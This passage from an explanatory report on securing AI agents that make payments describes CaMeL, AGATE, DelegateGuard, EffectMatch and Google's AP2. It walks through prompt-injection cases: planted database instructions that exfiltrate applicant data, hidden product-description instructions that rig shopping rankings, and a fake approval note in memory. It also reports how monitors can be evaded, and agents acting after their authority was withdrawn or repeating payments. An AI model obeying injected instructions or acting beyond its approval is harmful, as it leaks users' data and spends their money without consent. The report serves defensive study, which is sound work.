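CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One sub-agent read the applicants' records from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction, and another sent the messages. All three agents used CaMeL without policies.

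The first two followed their programs correctly. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. The model then wrote a program that sent the applicants' details to both Julie and an outside email address.

The fix is to send the instruction and the data separately. The messaging agent's planning model receives "send this summary to Julie", while the summary stays in a variable that the model can't read. The interpreter enforces this separation and carries the data's labels across to the messaging agent. In the researchers' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with the fix. The 0.2% is low, but all of those attacks succeeded because of how data passed between agents, and an attacker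 who knew about this gap could target it.

### When a trusted source is wrong

A label records where data came from, and the company decides whether to trust that source. Labels could have blocked the earlier fraud against Clara's employer, in which the agent copied a new account number from an email into the company's records. If the fraudster had instead persuaded an employee to type the number in, the records would contain a false number with a trusted label. CaMeL would then let the payment through because the account matched the one in the records.

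Companies will also sometimes have to use broad labels. Microsoft and GitHub label everything from a private code repository as trusted, although an employee could easily paste a customer's message into one. FIDES and CaMeL assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues state that their work doesn't address mistakes a model makes when it isn't under attack.

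Labels also don't capture the purpose of an action. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a label check can establish whether certain data may go to a certain recipient, but not who is using that permission or why. If the support agent may send a customer her own records, the labels will allow it to send all of them even when she asked about only one delivery. They also wouldn't stop a duplicate payment.

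## AGATE and related systems: checking each action against what the agent has already done

A reference monitor with memory checks each action against a record of what the agent has already done, so it could stop the duplicate payment that the labels in CaMeL and FIDES would let through.

As in Dongol's model, the monitor reads its stored state before each tool call and then updates it. The state might include how much the agent has spent, what it has read and which approvals it still has. The monitor can allow a call, refuse it or hold it for a person to decide. The agent must not be able to alter the stored state, because it could then lower its recorded spending and exceed its limit.

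### The records AGATE keeps

AGATE, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, checks each action against what the agent has already done. No language model takes part in its decisions, so a persuasive email can't influence them. The company writes AGATE's rules in a configuration that the agent can't change. AGATE keeps three records while the agent works.

AGATE keeps a ledger of what the agent is authorised to do. The company can authorise a type of action in advance, with limits on the target, the amount per call, the total amount, the number of uses and the time. A user can also approve a single request, but this approval covers only the exact tool and arguments, and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. AGATE deducts from the ledger just before an allowed call runs, so a payment that fails still uses up some of the budget.

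Text that claims an approval exists never enters the ledger. In one test, a memory file falsely stated that the user had approved all refunds indefinitely. When no tools were authorised in advance, AGATE refused the refund because the ledger contained no such approval.

AGATE also records where text came from by storing fingerprints of 12-character stretches of whatever the agent reads, rather than attaching labels to the data. Before a call sends anything across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing text with those fingerprints. If they match, the company's policy determines whether text from that source may go to that destination.

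The last record tracks repeated effects. AGATE groups requests by what they act on, such as a file or a payee, and asks for a new approval when one recurs. Otherwise, the default approval would let an agent make the same payment three times.

AGATE also protects long-term memory. If an agent tries to write to a protected memory file, AGATE saves a draft for a person to review. This would help with the gap in Meta's Rule of Two, where a false note left in one session carries over to the next. However, the protection covers only the supported writing tools.

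### Six calls through AGATE

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent read emails and unpaid bills, and email suppliers. It also authorises up to five payments today to suppliers on file, each of at most €1,000 and together at most €2,000. Under AGATE's published rules, six calls could go like this:

| Call | Decision | Authority left | Sources on record | Payment requests on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
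| 1. Read supplier A's invoice email | Allow | €2,000, 5 payments | A's email | None |
| 2. Read the list of unpaid bills | Allow | €2,000, 5 payments | A's email, bills list | None |
| 3. Pay A €900 | Allow | €1,100, 4 payments | No change | A: 1 |
| 4. Pay A €900 again because the bank was slow to reply | Hold; Clara refuses | €1,100, 4 payments | No change | A: 2 |
| 5. Pay B €900 | Allow | €200, 3 payments | No change | A: 2, B: 1 |
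| 6. Email A a receipt that includes B's prices, copied from the bills list | Refuse | €200, 3 payments | No change | A: 2, B: 1 |

A check that kept no record of earlier actions would allow all six. AGATE holds the fourth because it has recorded a payment to A, and refuses the sixth because the text matches a source that must stay inside the company under its policy. If the agent then tried to pay a third supplier €300, AGATE would hold that payment too, because only €200 remains.

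The example also shows some of AGATE's limits. AGATE groups payments by payee, so it would hold a second, genuine bill from A. If the agent described B's prices in its own words, the text would probably no longer match and the email would go out. The company also couldn't simply forbid payments that use an account number found in an email, because a genuine invoice usually repeats the number on file. It would have to restrict the payees instead, and even then AGATE's target check can pass a request with several recipients when only one of them is authorised.

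### What the tests of AGATE measured

Zhang and colleagues collected 153 attack sequences, but much of their testing was on agents without AGATE. When the text made the attack fairly obvious, agents carried it out in 12 of 46 runs. When the attack looked like routine work, they carried it out in 23 of 52. The two sets of runs used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the argument that a model can't be relied on to notice when ordinary steps add up to an attack.

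The researchers ran 76 of the attacks on two harnesses without a monitor, for 152 runs, and separately ran 63 scenarios with AGATE, for 252 runs. They did not report results for the same attacks on the same harness with and without AGATE, so there is no reliable figure for how many attacks AGATE prevents.

The closest available test used 12 business scenarios. The agent made the targeted type of call in all 12 on a harness where AGATE could only record its findings, and in two on a harness where AGATE could block calls. One of those two calls was harmless because the message went to its intended recipient. In the other scenario, AGATE refused a request connected with permanently deleting emails, and the agent then made a changed request that got through. The drop from 12 to two may have little to do with AGATE, because the instruction that brought the scenario's content into the agent's context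 reached only the harness that couldn't block calls.

False refusals are a clearer problem. AGATE refused at least one call in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight refusals, five came from legitimate reuse of text and two from different files with the same name. The researchers didn't measure how many of these tasks failed as a result, or how much AGATE delays a live agent. They tested its speed only on logged events, and it replayed 5,033 of them in 0.24 seconds.

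### Limits on a series of payments

Spending limits are easier to enforce than rules about copied text, because software can add up payments exactly. Suppose an agent that orders office supplies may spend up to £100 per payment. If it got stuck in a loop and paid £90 every minute, it would spend £43,200 in eight hours without exceeding that limit.

A daily total prevents this. *APEX*, a design for agents that pay for online services, uses the obvious rule, as *APEX* (2026) describes:

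allow the payment only if spent today + amount ≤ daily budget

With a budget of £300, the agent could make three payments. A fourth would bring the total to £360, so the monitor would refuse it.

If two agents share the account, the result depends on how they share the total:

| Arrangement | £90 payments allowed | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, £300 daily total | 3 | £270 |
| Two agents, each with its own £300 total | 6 | £540 |
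| Two agents, one shared total, but both check it at the same moment after two payments | 4 | £360 |
| Two agents, one shared total, with the check and the update in a single step | 3 | £270 |

In the third arrangement, both agents see that £180 has been spent from the account. Each calculates that its payment would bring the total to £270, and both pay. To prevent this, the monitor has to check the total and add the payment in one indivisible step, called an atomic update. The second agent would then see that £270 had already been spent.

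*Agent libOS* (2026) does something similar by reserving budget for each call. An early check can reject a call that would clearly exceed the budget, but it doesn't set any budget aside. Before the call runs, the system reserves the most the call could use, then corrects the amount afterwards. If nobody can tell whether the call took effect, the system counts the full reservation as used.

The company could also divide the budget between the agents. *Concordat* (2026) does this when one agent gives work to another, subtracting the sub-agent's allowance from the parent's. This is safe but can leave money unused. If each agent had £150, each could make one £90 payment but not a second, even though £120 would remain between them. The system must also reject negative allowances. An early version of Concordat accepted them, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving a sub-agent a negative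 allowance.

Several systems do not track total spending themselves. AGATE's limits apply to each grant, so two grants of £300 can add up to £600. The Agent Identity Protocol sets a budget ceiling for each token and makes the software running the agents responsible for adding up what they spend (*AIP*, 2026). *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, warns that colluding agents can split spending between them while each stays within its own rules.

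Payment companies already offer cumulative limits, but these may not be exact. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a cardholder's limit covers all their cards, so one limit could cover two agents with separate cards under the same cardholder. But new spending can take up to 30 seconds to appear in the total, and an agent paying £90 every second could spend about £2,700 in that time. Stripe's daily limits also reset at midnight UTC, so an agent with a £300 limit could spend £270 just before midnight and £270 just after.

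British contactless cards combine limits in much the same way. A rule from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, allows a payment of up to £100 without authentication if the earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than £300, or number no more than five. The £300 test counts only earlier payments, so a customer could make four £90 payments before it required a PIN. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, says banks with strong fraud controls have been able to change these limits since March 2026.

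### One approval and two payments

A spending total doesn't show whether a payment is new or a repeat. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with approval for one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds but the confirmation is lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. If the system records only that the first token was used, it may issue a second token and send another $500.

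Agents often repeat an action when its result is unclear. Xu and colleagues gave agents an unclear result in 10,152 runs, and the agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of them. When a confirmation was lost, the figure was 58.0%.

CapLease ties the authority to the action and the user's confirmation rather than to a token. A new token for the same payment therefore doesn't come with a new budget, even if the system crashes and restarts. CapLease also gives the bank the same reference number on every attempt. A bank that recognises the number returns the earlier result instead of paying again. If the bank ignores the number, CapLease can't guarantee that the payment is made only once.

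In tests with 282 high-risk actions, eight programs tried to use the same authority at once, and CapLease never let more than one through. A central ledger with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the token's format. The whole procedure took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

### Authority that ends before the payment

An agent can also lose its authority between approval and action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found 17 security advisories of this general kind for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script even after somebody had rewritten it.

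Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such changes. The agents' instructions allowed them to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. When these stopped holding and the agents were not notified, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the agents were notified, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. Notifying an agent helps, but Clara might withdraw her approval after the agent has read its last message.

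Checking again just before the payment narrows this gap but doesn't close it. In one test, the approval service withdrew an approval after the software had rechecked it but before the agent changed a record in another system. The unauthorised change went through in all 15 runs. To close the gap, the system that makes the change has to check the authority and make the change in one indivisible step.

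This is harder when the approval and the payment belong to different services. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, CommitGate, the approval service issues a short-lived reservation for one exact action. The payment service uses up the reservation as it makes the change, which prevented all 15 unauthorised changes. But if Clara withdraws her approval after the reservation has been issued, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but makes slow, legitimate payments more likely to fail. CommitGate added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial decision compared with a simpler authorisation check.

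The monitor must also check that its pieces of evidence refer to the same thing. Suppose Clara approves version 7 of an invoice, and the supplier then sends version 8. Clara's manager approves version 8 but later withdraws that approval. The monitor could find that Clara's approval is still active and that version 8 is current, and wrongly allow the payment even though no active approval covers version 8.

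### DelegateGuard: authority tied to a purpose

AGATE's authority ledger limits what an agent may do and how often, but it doesn't record what the task is for. DelegateGuard, by Tran-Truong and colleagues, includes a purpose in each grant. The grant also specifies its holder, the kinds of data it covers, the operations and destinations it permits, and how many more times the holder may delegate.

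If the invoice agent had a grant for `invoices/pay`, it could give a sub-agent one for `invoices/pay/read-pdf`. As with narrowed tokens, the sub-agent can't receive any permission its parent lacks. Before every action, DelegateGuard also checks that each grant above the sub-agent's is still active, so if Clara cancels the task, a sub-agent that starts late can't use the old permissions.

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks from five office tasks and paired each with a harmless version. In a test where agents could exchange messages and retry after a refusal, private data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without protection and in nine with DelegateGuard. The agents completed all 45 harmless tasks. Each check takes one to two microseconds.

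All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. DelegateGuard checks the declared kind of data and its destination, but not the content or the amount. The researchers prove that no monitor with this limitation can prevent secrets from leaving through a permitted public channel. In a test with scripted agents, a filter that looked for the secret stopped every leak but reduced completion of the harmless tasks to 20%.

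In that test, a simple list of permitted destinations allowed leaks just as rarely as DelegateGuard. But DelegateGuard also stopped all ten other cases, in which an agent used cancelled authority or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination, while the list stopped none of them. DelegateGuard's protection depends heavily on the original grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to the grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

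The stated purpose is a fairly weak check. It is a short text that arrives with the agent's request, so a compromised agent could describe a subscription renewal as an invoice payment, and DelegateGuard would then have to rely on its other limits. The check would also miss a bill being paid twice, because both payments have the right purpose.

### Checking the outcome as well as the action

An action with the right authority and purpose can still have effects that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team from AGATE's, describes an agent that marks an invoice as paid. This sets off a database trigger, code that runs automatically after certain changes, which creates a notification. The agent requested only the change to the invoice, so a monitor that inspects the request can't detect the notification.

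Their system, EffectMatch, needs the application to specify the approved changes in advance. It runs the action inside a database transaction, which holds the changes back until it either saves or discards them all. It then compares what actually changed with what the application approved:

approved = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

actual = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification}

EffectMatch saves the changes only if the two sets are identical and it can confirm that it has observed every relevant change. Here it discards both changes and records the rejection, so that later steps don't treat the invoice as paid.

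Haoran Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. They introduced faults such as missing writes and altered values, and 117 of the resulting runs ended in the wrong state. EffectMatch rejected all 117 and saved the changes from all 36 runs without faults. A conventional safeguard that discarded changes after a tool error caught none of the 117, because the faults produced no errors.

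In a larger test with 206 tasks, EffectMatch again saved every correct result and no incorrect ones, but the approved outcome came from an earlier successful run, so the system had the right answer from the start. In a timing test on 18 tasks, it added a median of 1.08 milliseconds. This made the very fast local operations 4.35 times slower, but would hardly affect an agent waiting several seconds for a language model. A separate check of the database's configuration added about 15 milliseconds.

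A bank transfer goes through an outside service, so the company usually can't hold it inside its own database transaction. For requests to outside services, EffectMatch can restrict the request beforehand and inspect the result afterwards. If the result is wrong or unclear, it can stop the next steps, but it can't reverse the payment.

### Actions and rules the monitor lacks

These systems control only the actions that pass through them. If the invoice agent can also run commands on a computer that holds the bank's credential, it could make a payment without going through the monitor. The company should therefore give the credential only to the monitor or the payment service behind it, and block other network routes. In AGATE's tests, one harness integration could only record problems, not stop them. In another deployment, an effect appeared about 25 seconds after its tool had finished, and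 AGATE's logs contained no matching event.

The rules can also be wrong, and they are harder to edit when permissions get used up. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give the example of an agent that may delete file B once and file A once, with the monitor trying those permissions in that order. If somebody widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The agent can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A again. Agenra can check some such changes before a company adopts them, but Shivakumar and colleagues point out that a monitor can't enforce a requirement that the policy leaves out. Their proofs also assume that calls arrive one at a time, so they don't cover the two agents paying at the same moment.

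It takes work to state a task's purpose precisely enough to check actions against it. In one of EffectMatch's test tasks, a customer wants to cancel whatever hasn't shipped from an order. The approved outcome has to specify that the delivered phone stays on the order, the phone case is cancelled, and exactly 35 is refunded by the original method. With those details, EffectMatch could reject a refund of 36, which it could not have done with only an instruction to "cancel the order".

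The researchers wrote these specifications by hand and chose the faults themselves. Their perfect scores are good evidence that the comparison works when the specification is right, but not that companies will write correct specifications. For the invoice agent, an approved outcome of "invoice 4711 paid" would still match if the money went to a fraudster, unless it also specified the supplier's correct account number.

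## Google's Agent Payments Protocol: signed proof of what a buyer authorised

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The buyer signs a statement of what an agent may buy, from whom and for how much, and the shop and payment companies check the purchase against it. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its passkey login standards, where work on the core specification will continue, according to AP2.

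### Why payments assume that somebody is there

Someone who shops online usually sees the total, presses a button to pay and perhaps confirms with a fingerprint. The bank takes this as evidence that its customer wanted to pay that amount to that shop. If an agent chooses the shop, the time and the price, the bank does not have this evidence.

Most payment rules require a bank to be able to trace each payment to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised representative. But an agent's user may have given only a broad instruction, such as to buy the latest book on a topic at the best price. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) call this the "instruction gap" in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note from the International Monetary Fund. They warn that account holders could face payments they didn't expect, and that payment companies could face the resulting disputes. Banks'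 fraud checks also look for patterns in human behaviour, which are of little use when software starts the payment.

Customers already authorise some payments in advance. In its blog post *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026), the payments company GoCardless compares agents to Direct Debits and predicts that people will let agents handle regular bills before one-off purchases. With a Direct Debit, though, the customer at least knows who will collect the money.

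Davidovic and Tourpe recommend letting agents suggest payments but using fixed rules to decide whether to approve them, as a reference monitor does. AP2 is one way to do this. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Meta's Rule of Two is based on the same pessimism about prompt injection.

### Mandates and who signs them

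AP2 calls its signed statements mandates. A Checkout Mandate, which goes to the shop, covers what the agent may buy. A Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay. It goes to the credential provider, typically a digital wallet that holds the buyer's card details, and to the companies that process the payment. The credential provider therefore doesn't need to receive the contents of the basket.

A mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that hasn't happened yet, while a closed mandate authorises one exact purchase. In version 0.2, the current version, the documents work like this:

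| Document | Who signs it | What it fixes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The shop | The items, total price and seller, and often terms such as returns | The buyer, if present; otherwise the agent |
| Open Checkout Mandate | The buyer, or the agent's provider for her | Acceptable items, quantities and shops | The shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | The buyer, or the agent's provider for her | Price range, payees, payment methods and dates | The wallet, card network and payment processor |
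| Closed Checkout Mandate | The buyer (or provider) if she is present; otherwise the agent | One exact checkout | The shop |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The buyer (or provider) if she is present; otherwise the agent | One amount, payee and payment method for that checkout | The wallet, card network and payment processor |

Both closed mandates contain a hash of the shop's signed checkout, which links them. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the checkout. A thief who stole a closed Payment Mandate couldn't use it for a different checkout, because the hashes wouldn't match. An open mandate contains the agent's public key, so only that agent can produce a closed mandate from the open one.

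The buyer approves a mandate on a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, which displays the terms and asks for something like a fingerprint. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids using a language model for this step and requires ordinary code for every check on a mandate. However, the agent drafts the terms the buyer sees.

The signature may be the buyer's own or that of the company that provides the agent. In the first case, a bank or another issuer gives her a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with the matching key. In the second, the company obtains her approval and signs for her. The shop and the wallet then have to trust that company, which has an interest in the outcome if she later complains about its agent.

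### Approving a purchase now or in advance

If the buyer is present, she sees the final basket and signs both closed mandates. This is close to ordinary online shopping, and AP2 notes that a normal checkout could often replace it.

If the buyer wants the agent to buy something later, she instead signs open mandates that state her conditions. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them alongside her open mandates. The shop and the wallet check that the purchase meets her conditions.

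A buyer who leaves standing instructions gives up the chance to notice a mistake in the final basket before approving it, although many people would approve it out of habit. Her protection therefore depends on how well her conditions capture what she wants. Under AP2, a shop or wallet that doesn't recognise one of those conditions must refuse the mandate, and she can then approve the exact purchase herself. A shop can also require this approval if it isn't sure what she wants, for example because she hasn't specified a product.

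### Shoes for less than £80

Suppose Clara, shopping for herself this time, tells an agent: "buy these shoes in my size if they fall below £80." The agent drafts two open mandates, and she approves them with her fingerprint. They might contain these conditions:

| Condition | Value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One pair, with the product code for her size | The shop |
| Seller | Either of two named shops | The shop and the wallet |
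| Price | At most £79.99 | The wallet |
| Payment method | Her debit card | The wallet |
| Expiry | The end of the month | The shop and the wallet |

Ten days later, one of the shops cuts the price to £74 and charges £4 for delivery. It signs a checkout for £78, and the agent signs the closed mandates. Clara's wallet compares the amount, payee and card with her conditions, then releases a payment token for this purchase only. The agent passes the token to the shop with the Checkout Mandates, and the shop checks the product code and quantity. If the agent had added another item, this check would have failed. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

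If delivery had cost £7, the total would have been £81 and the wallet would have rejected the payment. Clara might have been happy to pay it, since the shoes cost less than £80. Her request didn't say whether the £80 limit included delivery, so the agent had to decide that when it wrote the mandate.

The price limit is in the Payment Mandate, which the shop doesn't normally receive. This matters because a shop that knew the buyer's limit could cut the price to exactly that amount. But AP2 allows a shop to be its own payment processor, and such a shop could presumably read the limit.

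Some details are easy to get wrong. In a sample mandate in AP2's documentation, the product code includes the shoe size but the product's title does not. If Clara's wallet showed her only the title, she couldn't tell that the agent had picked the wrong size. The documentation also defines price limits in pence or cents, so £79.99 is 7999, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50. If an agent wrote the limit in pence and the wallet read it as pounds, Clara's £79.99 limit would become £7,999.

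Both shops might also cut the price on the same day. Each would receive a valid order for one pair, so Clara would end up buying two. AP2 prohibits the agent from signing a second purchase under the same mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. Wallets and card networks may reject a second purchase but don't have to, so Clara depends largely on the software around the agent's key to prevent one. For repeat purchases, a mandate can include a total budget, which the wallet enforces with a running total much like AGATE's.

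AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandates last an hour, but an agent waiting for a sale may need one that lasts weeks, which gives an attacker more time to mislead it.

### What the records can prove in a dispute

If Clara complains to her bank, the mandates and receipts are good evidence of what each party approved. Suppose her mandate had the right product code but the agent ordered the wrong size. The code in the shop's signed checkout would differ from the one in her mandate, which would show that the shop should have refused the order. This evidence is useful because the shop has to check the items even though it profits from the sale.

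The records help Clara less if the mandate was wrong. If the agent put the wrong size in the mandate and she approved it, the records show that she authorised that size. Neither mandate has to include her original request. The agent's provider may have kept the conversation, but AP2 doesn't require it to.

The records also cannot show whether the agent chose sensibly. Suppose Clara had asked for comfortable running shoes and approved a list of ten pairs, each below £80. The agent could buy the worst-reviewed pair for £79 even if a much better pair cost £55. Every check would pass, and the records would prove that Clara allowed the purchase but would not explain why the agent chose that pair. AP2's documentation acknowledges that agents may make poor choices, and the protocol relies on the buyer's conditions to limit the harm.

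*The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, identifies a threshold question in such a dispute: whether the agent acted within its authority. The firm distinguishes express authority from implied authority, which gives the agent some discretion, as when a customer asks for her regular groceries every Sunday. A mandate can settle whether the agent kept to the express terms, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a substitute brand of coffee was part of the regular order.

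The bank may also struggle to get all the records. The wallet and the card network have the Payment Mandate, but only the shop and the agent have the Checkout Mandate, which identifies the goods, and both may have an interest in the outcome of a dispute. AP2 has no automated way to request the Checkout Mandate yet, and it does not specify how long companies must keep these records or how they should resolve disputes.

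### Testing the protocol with prompt injections

A seller can exploit the agent's freedom to choose. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this in *Whispers of Wealth* on a shopping system they built with an earlier version of AP2. The system had four agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash: one for the buyer, one for the shop, one for the payment processor and one that managed customers' payment details. The buyer was present to approve the purchase and always asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

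With ordinary product descriptions, no unsuitable product came first in ten trials. The researchers then hid an instruction in one product's description, and that product came first in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the buyer's request. The mandates were still valid, because the signatures protect the purchase the buyer approves and not the search that led to it.

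In a separate test, a malicious user tried to get other customers' data from the system. This worked in two of ten trials, and in three more the system made a partial attempt to access the data.

These tests were small and used one fairly old model. Two leaks in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56%. The leaks happened because a language model decided whose data to retrieve, which ordinary access control could have decided instead. The buyer in this set-up still had to approve the basket, so ranking a product first did not guarantee its purchase. The ranking result is more worrying for standing instructions, where nobody checks the agent's choice before it pays.

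It is unclear whether the study influenced version 0.2, but the new version partly addresses both problems. Its list of threats includes prompt injections that make an agent choose bad products. Version 0.2 limits the damage by preventing the agent from buying anything outside Clara's list or above her price limit. An injection can still determine which pair on the list the agent buys. If the agent read the product descriptions before drafting the list, an injection could also have added a product to it, and Clara would have to notice.

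Version 0.2 also requires ordinary code to check the Payment Mandate before the wallet releases a payment credential. Debi and colleagues had recommended such checks outside the model. The check protects the buyer's card, but it doesn't obviously protect other personal data that a shopping agent handles, such as her address.

### Evidence without a refund

Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), first published in The Conversation, argues that good records don't necessarily help a buyer. In his example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the payment service of the charge, and the agent's provider of the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

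Luitel lists five things that would make such a purchase accountable:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task
- limits specific to that task
- records that connect every stage of the transaction
- a check before each action
- protection against undetected changes to the records

AP2 provides much of this for purchases that use it. A user who only wanted a search would not have signed a mandate, so a shop that required one would have refused the order. But Luitel's agent has a login that the user approved weeks earlier, and the shop accepts it. AP2 can't prevent such an order unless shops refuse orders that agents place without a mandate.

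Even a complete set of records wouldn't oblige anyone to return the money. This is a fair criticism of AP2 as consumer protection, but its designers had a narrower aim. The documentation describes the records as evidence to help payment networks establish who is accountable. Google and the card networks do not appear to have replied publicly to the article.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would go further by requiring an agent acting for a user to show the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person and respect the user's reasonable expectations, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). That might give Clara a claim over the badly reviewed shoes, but she would need evidence of why the agent chose them, which AP2 doesn't record. The bill would also require real-time records of the agent's actions. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects questions about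 who is liable when an agent follows an ambiguous instruction or exceeds its authority because of a software error.

### Visa, Mastercard and x402

Other payment systems for agents focus on different parts of the problem. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop tell an approved shopping agent from a malicious bot by checking a signature on the agent's web requests. Mastercard Agent Pay registers agents and gives them tokens to use instead of the buyer's card number.

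With x402, an agent pays for something during an ordinary web request. The website responds with a price, the agent's wallet signs a payment, and the website delivers what the agent requested. The payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital currency that tracks the value of a conventional one such as the dollar. AP2 can use x402 as a payment method.

| System | What it authenticates | Who can refuse or reverse a payment | Who bears a loss |
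|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent, as one that Visa recognises | The shop or card issuer can refuse; the shop can give a refund, or the issuer can dispute the charge | Depends on card rules and payment law; no settled rule for an agent's mistakes |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A registered agent and its card token | The same as for Visa | The same as for Visa |
| x402 | The wallet that pays, but not the person behind it | The wallet or seller can refuse beforehand; afterwards, only the recipient can return the money | Usually the payer, unless the seller agrees to a refund |

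The last column is the least certain. One person quoted in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) describes liability as "wide open" and says companies are negotiating it with each other. Ant International, which runs the Alipay+ payment network, offers a money-back guarantee against risks specific to agents, but The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa* reports that the guarantee protects merchants rather than buyers.

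Ant is also working with Visa and Mastercard on a common way to identify agents. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, has published a framework for communicating a buyer's intent along with the payment, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*. Both projects should make it easier to establish what happened, but they don't determine who pays when an agent misjudges what its user wanted.

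### Strong customer authentication

For now, general payment rules in the UK and the EU also cover purchases made through agents. The two sets of rules are still very similar because the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 came from an EU directive.

Both require strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer must prove her identity with at least two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. The authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee.

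If Clara approves the final basket on her phone, this works much as it does for any other online purchase. Standing instructions are harder to handle this way because, when she signs the open mandate, the price is only an upper limit and the seller could be either of two shops. Her fingerprint is good evidence that she agreed to those conditions, but it isn't tied to the £78 payment the agent makes ten days later.

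The payment might be exempt from strong authentication. For example, a bank or payment processor with a low enough fraud rate can skip it for payments it considers low-risk. Subscriptions often rely on a different rule, under which the customer authenticates once and the merchant starts the later payments. This suits a shop that charges a monthly fee better than an agent that starts a purchase for the buyer. The bank can also ask Clara to authenticate again when the agent tries to pay, which AP2 supports. That is legally safest, but she would have to be available to approve a purchase she had delegated.

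GoCardless reports that a review for the UK's FCA similarly found that the payment rules assume a person approves each transaction and don't yet fit agents that act on standing instructions.

### When the buyer can get her money back

If a customer didn't authorise a payment, her bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to £35 of the loss (€50 in the EU), or all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the bank should have required strong authentication and didn't, she generally bears nothing unless she committed fraud.

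Whether Clara can use this right depends on what she agreed to. If her limit was £79.99 and the agent paid £95, she has a good argument that she didn't authorise the payment. If the agent paid £78 for a pair on her list, she probably did authorise it, even if an attacker's injected instruction caused the purchase. PYMNTS describes a similar dispute, in which an agent buys a more expensive product because it misread the buyer's preferences. The buyer might call the charge unauthorised while the bank considers it valid. Davidovic and Tourpe say that current rules make it hard to distinguish unauthorised use from a customer's negligence when an agent invents a detail and sends money to the wrong place.

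The bank has to prove that the customer authenticated the payment, and a record that somebody used her card may not prove that she authorised it. A signed mandate is stronger evidence, so AP2 could help Clara win a refund when the agent breaks her conditions, and help the bank refuse one when the agent keeps to them.

For ordinary goods, Clara's best remedy may be to cancel the purchase under consumer law rather than rely on payment law. Consumers in the UK and the EU can cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so she could send the shoes back, though she might have to pay for the return. This wouldn't help with another of AP2's examples, in which an agent spends up to $1,000 on two concert tickets, because tickets for a specific date are exempt.

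A UK law known as Section 75 gives credit card customers extra protection, but only for items costing more than £100. Card networks also run chargeback schemes that let a bank reclaim money from a shop. Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert* warns that it is not yet clear whether either applies to purchases made within an AI platform.

### Rules still to come

The UK government has confirmed that it will revoke the strong authentication requirements in the 2017 regulations so that the FCA can replace them with more flexible rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). In a consultation that closed on 6 October, the Treasury also asked how the rules on authentication, consent and liability should change for agents. BCLP's *UK Payment Services Regulation* (2026) explains that the EU will put its new requirements for payment companies directly into legislation, whereas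 the UK will leave most of its own to the regulator.

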